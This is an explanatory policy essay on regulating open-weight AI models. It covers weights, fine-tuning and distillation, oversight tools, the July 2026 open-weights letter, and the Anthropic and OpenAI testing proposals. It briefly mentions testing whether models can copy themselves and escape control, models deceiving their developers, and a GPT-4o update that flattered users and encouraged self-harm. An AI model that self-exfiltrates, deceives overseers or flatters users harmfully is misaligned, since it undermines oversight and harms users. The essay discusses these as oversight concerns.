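# Government oversight of open-weight AI models: shared support for regulation and the dispute over release rules

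## What open-weight models are and how governments can oversee a release

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, for anyone to download. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers, study it, change it and pass it on. Examples include DeepSeek R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and gpt-oss-120b, from the US company OpenAI. With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the weights stay on machines the developer controls, and people use the model through the developer's app or programming interface (API). Many developers of open-weight and closed models say they accept government oversight of the most capable models, but they disagree about what rules for releasing weights would be workable.

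### Weights, inference, fine-tuning and distillation

These models are neural networks, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The weights are the numbers that set those strengths. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training means feeding the network a vast number of examples and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. A language model learns from text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Nobody sets the weights by hand, and researchers still poorly understand how the trained model works internally.

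The result is still an ordinary computer file. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) presents six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The smallest takes up 2.2 gigabytes and is meant for phones. The largest has about 379 billion parameters (a parameter is roughly a single weight) and takes up 758 gigabytes, or two bytes per parameter. Although developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, copying a finished one only requires downloading it.

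Inference is the use of a trained model. When someone types a question, the computer runs it through the weights to produce an answer, without changing the weights. Running a large model takes a lot of specialised hardware, so someone who has the file may still be unable to use it. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than a home computer can hold. Many businesses therefore pay a host, a company that runs the open model on its own machines and sells access. The law firm Cooley calls this managed inference in *Unlocking the Weights*. The host can see what its customers do with the model, even though the original developer cannot.

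Fine-tuning is further training on a small, chosen set of data, which changes the model's weights. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of an engineer who retrains a general model on Stephen Sondheim's musicals so that it writes lyrics in his style. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and anyone with the weights can use it to undo that training. Some closed models allow fine-tuning too, but on the developer's terms. OpenAI's service, as Nobel and colleagues described it, kept the customer's data on OpenAI's servers and barred some kinds of material. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded copy faces no such limits and can publish the modified model.

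Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model. Some researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples. Because it requires only the other model's outputs, it also works on closed models, so some of a closed model's ability can spread while its weights stay private.

### The range of release

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a scale. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides the scale into six levels and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses seven, but four are enough for questions of oversight.

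| Type of release | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Closed service | Answers through an app or API, sometimes with fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Monitor use, patch the model, suspend accounts, withdraw the model |
| Limited access | The service or the weights, for approved users only | All of the above where it runs the model; where it hands over weights, mostly enforce a contract |
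| Open weights | The weights, for anyone to download | Publish a corrected version, issue warnings, ask hosting sites to delete files |
| Full open source | Weights, training data and code, free of use restrictions | The same as for open weights |

One way to limit access is to give the weights only to vetted researchers, much as UK Biobank, a medical database, shares its records. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) suggest this for the most capable models, along with "sandboxes" in which researchers experiment on a model without holding the raw weights. A vetted researcher who holds the weights can still leak them, so sharing them safely depends on that researcher's security.

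A developer can also move along the scale in stages, as the Chinese company Z.AI did in 2026 with its model GLM-5.3. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that vetted security partners evaluated the model first, that wider access and an API followed, and that Z.AI published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Moonshot's staging was simpler. The company launched Kimi K3 on its own services and promised, in *Kimi K3* (2026), to release the weights by July 27, 2026. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported that it posted them that day. A developer can change its plans at any point before it publishes the weights, but it cannot make the model closed again afterwards.

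Companies and newspapers often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. In software, the term means that people receive the source code and may use it for any purpose. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and code, and many come with a custom licence. The licence for Meta's Llama 3.2, for example, listed forbidden uses and excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users. K2-Horizon is a much fuller release. It includes the weights, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the code, the training logs and 380 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

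The difference matters most to people who want to build new models. With only the weights, they can fine-tune a model, but they cannot retrain it on a different mix of data or rebuild it to a different design. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) warns that an organisation relying on other people's weights may reach a "dead end" if the developer stops publishing them. Training data also helps outside researchers work out where a model's flaws come from. Releasing the extra material makes little difference to control over use, because the weights are all that anyone needs to run a model, fine-tune it or pass it on. A licence also does little to stop a determined user. Özcan and colleagues point out that Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models even though its terms prohibited military use.

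### What ends when the weights are out

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, and because the model ran on servers OpenAI controlled, this replaced the faulty version for its users. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have posted a corrected file but could not have made anyone switch to it.

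Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists what the developer of a closed model can do: update safety filters, revoke access, monitor usage, or shut the system down. All of these depend on users having to go through the developer. Filters, for instance, are separate programs that screen questions and answers, and a person running their own copy of a model can leave them off. That person also needs no account with the developer, so the developer has no account to suspend and cannot check who they are.

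Developers and hosting sites keep some control after a model's weights are published. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where developers usually post open models, can delete a file, which deters casual users but doesn't affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. Developers can hide identifying marks in the weights to help trace modified copies, though a skilled person can remove them. A developer that sells access to its own open model, as Moonshot does with Kimi K3, keeps every ordinary control over that service but loses control over everyone else's copies.

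### The tools of oversight

Governments have a fairly standard set of tools for overseeing a release. They run roughly from mildest to most forceful, except that liability comes last because it applies after the fact.

Disclosure, the lightest form of oversight, requires the developer to publish information about a model or give it to an authority. California's SB 53 makes developers of the most advanced models share how they govern and reduce risk, and the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires technical documentation. A developer can disclose this information without having control over the model, because it concerns what the developer did and knows.

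Incident reporting requires a developer to tell the authorities when something goes badly wrong. Guidelines from the EU's AI Office (2025) count serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents, including theft of a model's weights and cases where a model copies itself to an outside system. Reporting depends on the developer's control of the model. A company that runs its own model can find misuse in its records, whereas one that has published the weights will hear of it from researchers, the press or the police, if at all.

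Under mandatory testing, the developer must check a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, before making it available. Every developer still holds its model at that point, so the duty can apply to both open and closed releases. The developer of a closed model can test the product as customers will use it, including its filters, but Tse and colleagues argue that tests of an open-weight model should measure the most that a well-equipped outsider could get out of it by fine-tuning.

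In an independent audit, someone other than the developer tests the model or checks the developer's claims. Tse and colleagues argue that auditors of an open-weight model need full access to its weights and internal states, because people who want to tamper with the model will have that access too. Only the developer can grant it before release. Publishing the weights gives it to everyone, which makes oversight easier in this one respect.

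An authority may also be able to forbid a release, or the law may require its permission beforehand, which is called pre-release approval or licensing. Blocking a release requires only that the developer still has the only copies, but the conditions an authority might want to attach to its approval often require control afterwards too. The authority could approve a closed model on the condition that the company screens its customers and watches for misuse, then withdraw permission if things go badly. For open weights, those conditions stop working once someone downloads the model, so the authority has to be much surer of its decision. It can still ask for a staged release, which delays the irreversible step of publishing the weights.

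Of all the oversight powers, recall depends most on the developer's continuing control of the model. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to take a model off the market. It can also demand information, run its own evaluations, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The developer of a closed model can comply with a recall by switching off the service, but the developer of an open-weight model can only remove its own files and ask other sites to do the same, and copies on other people's machines will keep working.

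Liability makes someone pay for harm after it happens. It requires no control over the model, but it does require someone to hold responsible. With an open-weight model, that could be the developer, whoever removed its safeguards, the company hosting the altered version, or the user. Tse and colleagues treat the question of who is liable as unsettled. Liability can also influence companies before any harm occurs, since the prospect of a ruinous judgment may well change their behaviour more than a duty to file reports.

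### Training compute

A law that imposes any of these duties has to specify which models it covers. Several laws use training compute because capability, the more natural test, is hard to measure and harder to predict. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU, for example, treats training compute above 10²³ FLOP as one sign that a model counts as general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

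For a standard language model there is a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the work done on each token. The model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction, and then about four more to work out how each weight should change. The dense 32B model in the K2-Horizon family (dense meaning that every parameter works on every token) has 32.2 billion parameters, leaving aside those that only convert tokens to numbers and back. Its pre-training, the long first stage, used 22 trillion tokens:

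6 × 32.2 billion × 22 trillion ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is an approximation. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training, puts the true multiplier between 5 and 8 in most cases, and later training stages add to the total. The AI Office guidelines allow an error of up to 30%. The figure is useful to a regulator because a developer can calculate it before training has finished, whether or not it plans to publish the weights.

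Training compute is less closely linked to capability. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, counts only these active parameters when estimating such a model's training compute. K2-Horizon includes a mixture-of-experts model with 36 billion parameters, of which about 4.7 billion are active. It was trained on the same 22 trillion tokens as the dense model, so its estimated compute is 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about a seventh of the dense model's. A legal threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore cover only the dense model, even though the mixture-of-experts model equals it or comes within a few points of it on every benchmark K2 Team reports for both.

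Distillation weakens the link further. Under the EU guidelines, a developer that trains a student model does not have to count the compute used to train the teacher model.

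## What both camps accept and where the agreement ends

In the summer of 2026, companies that publish weights and companies that keep them private argued in public over whether the US government should restrict open-weight models. None of the leading developers on either side asked for a ban, and both sides accepted that a developer cannot take back weights after publishing them. They agree less about compulsory safety tests. Anthropic and OpenAI want a law requiring tests of the most capable models, but a letter defending open weights, signed by more than 270 companies and organisations, doesn't mention such a law.

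### Positions from 2023 to 2025

At a US Senate subcommittee hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a new agency to license any AI project "above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. The agency could also take the licence away. A model would have to pass specific tests before deployment, such as a check on whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and independent experts would audit the results. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them.

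Senator Jon Ossoff asked which systems the law should cover. Altman answered that a compute threshold would be the easiest to write, but that he would prefer one based on capability, such as whether a model could help create new biological agents. Smaller companies, researchers and open-source developers would work under a different framework, though he thought they might still need some rules. That division depended on open models staying below the threshold, and Altman did not tell Ossoff what should happen to one that crossed it. The question became pressing in July 2026, when Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models.

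At that same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM, which later signed the 2026 letter, proposed an alternative to licensing. She asked for "precision regulation," which means rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the models themselves.

Supporters of open models set out their position in October 2023 in Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. More than 1,800 people signed it, including Yann LeCun of Meta and Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral. The signatories conceded that malicious people can abuse open models, but said the same of proprietary ones, and warned that rushing into "the wrong kind of regulation" could concentrate power. But one of their aims was to help regulators adopt tools for monitoring large AI systems. They also acknowledged that they disagreed among themselves about how developers should manage and release open-source AI.

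Mozilla supports AI regulation but is wary of rules on releasing open models. Mozilla Foundation's *Sign the Petition* calls for enforceable regulation of AI and rejects self-regulation. In a joint letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, Mozilla (2024) urged the White House and Congress to use "great caution" in deciding whether to regulate the publication of open models at all.

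OpenAI's support for regulation has been less steady. Fortune (2025) reported that when Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI. By September 2026, OpenAI was again asking Congress for binding rules.

### The July 2026 letter and its signers

The launch of Kimi K3 set off the 2026 argument, and the Trump administration then reportedly considered banning Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) in his first post on X. Microsoft also published the letter.

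The list of signers grew quickly, so several early reports of it are now out of date. At first, 25 companies and groups signed. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the leading developers of closed models, had not. OpenAI and Google joined that weekend. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* counted 77 names on July 28 and reported that Amazon had not signed, but Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found Amazon among 235 signers on August 2. A day later, Microsoft put the total at more than 270. The published list includes Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, but not Anthropic, which Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* described as the only frontier lab to decline.

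The signers wrote that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the original developer loses control of them and because modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argued that prohibition was the wrong response and asked policymakers to help startups and researchers get computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Because of the word "premature", a company could sign the letter whether it thinks restrictions will be justified once a model can help build a biological weapon or expects never to support any.

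### Anthropic's reply and OpenAI's position

In a reply Anthropic published on July 27, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that banning US businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the people likely to launch cyberattacks or biological attacks are not legitimate US businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

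On September 9, OpenAI's head of global affairs set out the company's position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough and called for mandatory national rules based on capability, including common testing requirements and independent assessment. Lehane also reaffirmed OpenAI's signature on the July letter and warned against letting frontier safety policy become "open-weights policy by another name".

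| Issue | Signers of the letter, July 24 | Anthropic, July 27 | OpenAI, September 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibiting open weights | Against | Against | Against using safety rules to restrict open weights indirectly |
| Risks of open release | The developer loses control, and altered copies are hard to trace or reverse | Safeguards and monitoring are very hard to apply, and nobody can withdraw the weights | Open models will increasingly approach today's frontier and spread widely |
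| Compulsory testing | No position; they favour evaluation and "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" | For every sufficiently capable model, open or closed | For the few laboratories developing the most capable systems |
| Exemptions | Not discussed | Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities | Startups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier |
| Attack and defence | Defenders need models comparable to those attackers use | Wide access may well help attackers more | Open models can be part of the solution, particularly in cybersecurity |
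| Distillation | Targeted measures against unlawful copying, with no sweeping limits on the technique | Targeted measures, with a crackdown on industrial-scale operations | Not discussed |

OpenAI can hold both positions because it wants the duties to depend on capability, and because Lehane thinks most open models compete on cost, speed and control, well behind the frontier. A law aimed at the frontier would then cover almost none of them. But Lehane also expects open models to come closer to today's frontier, and his essay does not explain what a laboratory would have to do before publishing the weights of a model that had reached it. Altman's answer to Ossoff three years earlier did not explain this either.

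Amodei and the letter's signers agreed on more than their public quarrel suggested. Like them, he thought open weights widen access to AI, give customers more control and, for some uses at least, strengthen competition. He mainly objected to their confidence about safety. He thought it at least as likely that open weights make safeguards harder to develop and help attackers more than defenders. In biology, for example, he argued that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while building a defence would take years. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions, and did not ask governments to assume in advance that open models are more dangerous.

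### How many companies accept binding rules

Amodei called compulsory testing "close to a consensus", and some later events support that. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company, xAI, signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reported that on December 3 they agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that they also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. All of these companies except Anthropic had also signed the open-weights letter, either themselves or through their parent company.

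The accord is not binding, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. Nvidia and Meta have accepted outside scrutiny of their work, but a company can do that and still oppose a law that would let a government stop it from publishing a model. Only six companies are party to the accord, so most of the letter's other signers have not made even this commitment.

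The two companies that want binding rules have also disagreed about how strict those rules should be. In Massachusetts, Anthropic backed a version of a safety bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state attorney general sue companies that failed to comply. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had endorsed a version without either provision. By September, Lehane had listed independent audits in Massachusetts among the measures OpenAI supported and written that the company had reconsidered some other state bills because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

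### Opponents of licensing and supporters of a halt

Some influential people want no licensing regime. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, adviser to President Trump and former White House "AI czar", has compared an AI regulator to the DMV, the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reported Sacks's argument that models would wait in long queues for approval while China, which would not adopt the same constraints, moved ahead. Sacks also thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize", so he sees spreading it widely as a safety measure in itself. Kahn was not persuaded, pointing out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000.

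Trump's executive order of June 2 expressly gives agencies no authority to require a licence or permit before a developer releases a model, but the government has intervened anyway. That month its export controls kept Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had to work "very closely with the government" before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the administration's officially voluntary review process a de facto licensing system.

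Campaign groups such as PauseAI object for the opposite reason. They want governments to halt the training of the most powerful models until there is good evidence that developers can build them safely. A testing law would not satisfy them, because development would continue as long as each new model passed. Some people at AI companies have moved partway towards this view. In late July more than 1,100 employees, with Anthropic's support, asked the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. OpenAI's Lehane wrote that governments need shared standards for when development should slow or stop. Neither the employees nor OpenAI asked for an immediate halt.

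### Commercial interests and the charge of regulatory capture

Nearly every company in this argument stands to gain from its own position. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free alternatives put pressure on its prices. Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese open models would protect US AI companies from competition, though he wrote that this had never been his goal. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run open models on their own machines. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, which could make businesses running open models more important to its sales. Meta and Mistral publish weights themselves. Replit, a coding company that builds on other developers' models, wants cheaper ones, and its president told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

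Commercial interest does not predict every position. OpenAI and Google depend on closed models much as Anthropic does, but both signed the letter. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may fear government control over which models companies can offer, which would threaten closed models as well as open ones.

Sacks has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. In October 2025, he wrote that the company was using fear to promote rules and was "principally responsible" for state laws that were damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks repeated the charge in 2026, arguing that Anthropic wants rules so strict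 that only Anthropic could easily comply, which would shut out startups and open-source models.

Amodei answered in August that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He said many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. He thought whether regulation leads to capture or restrains corporate power depends on what the rule contains.

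The exemptions are a good answer for small startups, but they do not help a large company that wants to publish the weights of a frontier model, since it would face the full rule. If the rule required only a test, the burden might be much the same for open and closed developers. If it also required developers to monitor users or withdraw a faulty model, only closed developers could comply, and the rule would favour closed models even if that was not the intent. The charge of capture is therefore hard to judge until someone specifies what developers must do after the test.

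*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration, while preparing its framework for reviewing frontier models, showed the text to large companies and largely left out open-source developers. Large companies could benefit from this secrecy without having lobbied for it.

### The points in dispute

- **Compulsory testing.** Anthropic and OpenAI want a law that requires it for the most capable models. Sacks opposes any agency whose approval developers would have to wait for, and the letter's signers have no common position.
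- **Grounds for a restriction.** Amodei wants tests to reveal dangerous capabilities before release. The signers want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and they did not say whether a bad test result would count as one.
- **Consequences of a bad result.** If a test finds a dangerous capability, it is unclear what would make the model acceptable for open release. Neither the letter, Amodei's reply nor Lehane's essay answers this.
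- **The effect on safety.** The signers expect wide access to help defenders find and fix weaknesses. Amodei thinks it may help attackers more, especially in biology.
- **The reach of an exemption.** Anthropic and OpenAI would both spare small developers. They have not settled how a rule should treat a well-funded company that publishes weights at or near the frontier.
- **Models from other countries.** Amodei believes testing has to be global to work and that China might cooperate on biological weapons. Sacks expects China to refuse the constraints and gain an advantage.
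- **Distillation.** Anthropic wants a crackdown on industrial-scale operations. Some advocates of open models fear that treating distillation as theft would lead to restrictions on models that developers built independently.

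## The case for testing open and closed models under the same rule

Amodei's proposal to test open and closed models alike is based on what a model can do. If a model can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, it has that ability whether the company sells access to it or posts its weights for download. A company cannot recover weights it has published, so testing has to happen before release. Testing also has to cover every developer of such models, because holding back a dangerous model does little to protect the public if a rival publishes one with the same abilities.

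Özcan and colleagues give an example from mid-2025. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That July, DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The comparison shows that two companies could treat models of similar ability very differently, with no common standard for judging which was right. It doesn't show that R1 was dangerous, because those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons.

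A shared test would also let a company publish the weights of a model that passed without first showing that open release is safe in general.

### Amodei's aviation analogy

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and medicines, which are valuable but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He wants the US to regulate the models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft, with technical tests, audits and the power to keep unsafe products off the market.

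In 2023 and 2024, nobody knew exactly what form AI's risks would take, and Amodei feared that early laws would create pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, and thought that requirements of little value could easily take up 95% of the compliance work. In 2025, Anthropic therefore backed laws that mainly required developers to disclose their safety practices. Amodei now thinks disclosure is not enough, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that a frontier model can put banks, infrastructure and national security at risk through cyberattacks.

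Under his proposal, the government could have an unsafe release "blocked or reversed". Aviation regulators can refuse to certify a design and can ground aircraft already in service, which can prevent further deaths from a fault that certification missed. A regulator of open-weight models can block a release but not reverse it, so its test has to be right more often than an aircraft inspection does. The regulator also has to judge a model that users can modify.

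Amodei thinks the most powerful AI systems may soon be less like aeroplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and that governments may then need stricter rules than the ones he proposes now.

### Anthropic's proposed rule

Anthropic (2026) turned the analogy into a proposal for legislation, the *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly with the US federal government in mind. It would apply to a developer that meets both parts of a threshold:

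- It develops models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

By the usual estimate, training a model with 300 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over the compute threshold. The dense K2-Horizon model doesn't reach half the threshold. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year.

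Developers over the threshold would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a safety framework describing how they test and make decisions, and a report on their overall risks every six months. Whenever they released a model materially more capable or less well protected than earlier ones, they would also publish a system card reporting its abilities and test results. They would have to tell the agency about any critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it.

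Each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator, with no financial interest in the company, within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would read the unredacted reports, question the developer and work with its most capable models, then publish a review stating any disagreement with the company's assessment. Anthropic worries that companies would shop around for lenient evaluators. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and, when the stakes are high, assign the best-rated ones at random. A government body could eventually take over the evaluations.

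Anthropic is less definite about enforcement and offers a range of options. The central one would let the agency act when it identified any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the developer's models, as deployed and with their safeguards active, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

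The agency could then fine the developer, forbid it to deploy more covered models until it corrects the violation or, in extreme cases, make it restrict access to models already in use. Anthropic also suggests ways to stop the agency abusing these powers. Lawmakers could make the agency go to court for each remedy, with temporary orders for emergencies, and let it act only on the listed violations, not on its own opinion of a model's risk. They could also require it to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and let developers quickly challenge its actions before a judge.

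The framework does not mention open-weight models, and parts of it suit them poorly. Its critical safety incidents include the theft of a model's weights, but anyone can download the weights of an open model. Its six-monthly risk reports cover models a developer "serves externally", and it is unclear whether that includes a model that other people run on their own machines.

The remedies are a bigger problem because, read literally, they don't require anyone to clear a model before its first release. They only let the agency forbid a developer's next model after someone finds a fault in the current one. Amodei's essay goes further and would let the government block the same model that a third party had assessed as too dangerous. The difference might be a few weeks of exposure for a closed model, but for an open one it determines whether the law can do anything about the model that failed.

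The same standard could also produce different results for open and closed models. Suppose a company could either sell a model behind filters and account checks or publish its weights. If evaluators judge the model as deployed, the closed version might pass and the open version fail, even though the weights are identical. The company would have trouble calling this discrimination, because the evaluators measured the risk left after safeguards in both cases. But companies that publish weights could expect to fail more often.

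By November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) had set out new principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five, including one calling for evaluators who work inside AI companies with employee-like access. Such evaluators could be especially helpful with open-weight models, because they would see a model while its developer still held the only copy.

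### OpenAI's evaluation without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days before Anthropic's framework, clearly puts the evaluation before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that already tests models companies volunteer, would do the evaluation. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them. CAISI would examine each model's abilities, safeguards and remaining risk.

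CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a provision-by-provision critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that this makes a "mandatory" evaluation close to advisory. Khan thinks publicity and later liability can work for most risks but cannot undo a catastrophe. The deadline makes the problem worse because CAISI is most likely to miss it when several capable models arrive at once. Khan would replace automatic permission with something like a time-limited extension. Khan also sees merit in OpenAI's design because no single government censor can block a release. Supporters of open weights may well value that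 if they suspect a cautious agency would always find a reason to refuse.

The missing veto matters more for open models. A company that releases a closed model against CAISI's advice can still add filters when customers or journalists complain, but a company that publishes weights against that advice can't change the copies people have already downloaded. Publishing the findings could also help attackers choose which free model to download, unless the developer withheld the sensitive details. OpenAI's blueprint doesn't discuss any of this. Khan points out that the blueprint's incident-reporting duty would also miss open models in practice.

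In July, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that CAISI could shift safety policy to rely more on preventing harm and less on accountability afterwards. Without the power to stop a release, CAISI could prevent harm only when companies took its advice. Many probably would, because OpenAI's plan keeps them liable for severe harms and ignoring a public warning would look terrible in court. A company that was in financial trouble or sincerely thought CAISI was wrong might not. Congress seems to be moving towards Anthropic's answer. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that three serious bills would let the government block dangerous models.

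### Openness in proportion to demonstrated safety

A regulator also has options in between approving a release and refusing it. Özcan and colleagues propose that the stronger the evidence of a model's safety, the more openly its developer may release it. The developer could present that evidence in a safety case, which sets out precise claims about a system, the evidence for them and the reasoning that connects the two. The UK AI Security Institute uses this method.

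Most models could stay fully open under this plan. If a model crossed a risk threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer would offer it only to vetted researchers, through sandboxes. The tiers could also change. For example, better ways of tracing copies might one day let developers publish models they would have to restrict today.

Graded release also shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who has to show that a model is safe enough before publishing its weights. If tests are inconclusive, the weights stay private. Under Anthropic's fourth violation, by contrast, the agency acts when somebody finds a significant risk, so a model with inconclusive tests stays on the market. The government can lift a restriction later, but nobody can take back published weights, which is a good argument for putting the burden on developers near the frontier.

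An agency that takes the blame for disasters, but not for delays, may never find the evidence good enough. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models might not qualify for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them. Restricted access also costs money, because someone has to vet the researchers, run the sandboxes and watch for leaks. When Özcan and colleagues wrote, the field had no agreed thresholds for sorting models into tiers.

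### A dangerous model found a month after release

Suppose a US company spends $2 billion a year on AI research and trains the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP model described above, so it meets both parts of Anthropic's threshold. The company tests the model for the four risks, publishes a system card and gives a qualified evaluator full access. Neither the company nor the evaluator finds anything serious, and the company publishes the weights on March 1. On April 1, outside researchers show that a new way of prompting the model lets it break into the control systems of water utilities.

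The agency can't act without a violation. The reports are complete, and the evaluator was qualified and had enough time, so the only remaining basis for action is a finding of significant risk. If Congress has barred the agency from relying on its own opinion, the company or the evaluator has to make that finding. Their next scheduled assessment could be months away, and people will keep downloading the model in the meantime. The 15-day rule for incidents may not help, because Anthropic's definition covers harm that has already occurred, tampering with or theft of weights, and models that deceive their developers. The researchers have only shown that an attack is possible. Congress could close this gap by requiring developers to report any newly discovered dangerous ability and have the model evaluated again.

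If the evaluator quickly confirms the danger, the government can still fine the company, but the fine won't change what people can do with the model. It might make other developers more careful, though it would be an odd punishment for a company that had done everything the law required.

A ban on further models is also effective against the company, but it lasts until the company corrects the violation, and it's unclear how the company could. A closed developer could patch its model, have the evaluator check the patch and resume business. The open-weight company can publish a safer version, but the dangerous one stays in circulation, so under a strict reading of the rule the ban would never end. The agency would probably have to accept another remedy, such as better tests for the next model, and a well-written law would specify the acceptable remedies in advance.

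Restricting access is the only remedy aimed at the model itself, and it largely fails because anyone who saved the weights in March can keep using them even after the company and the hosting sites take the files down.

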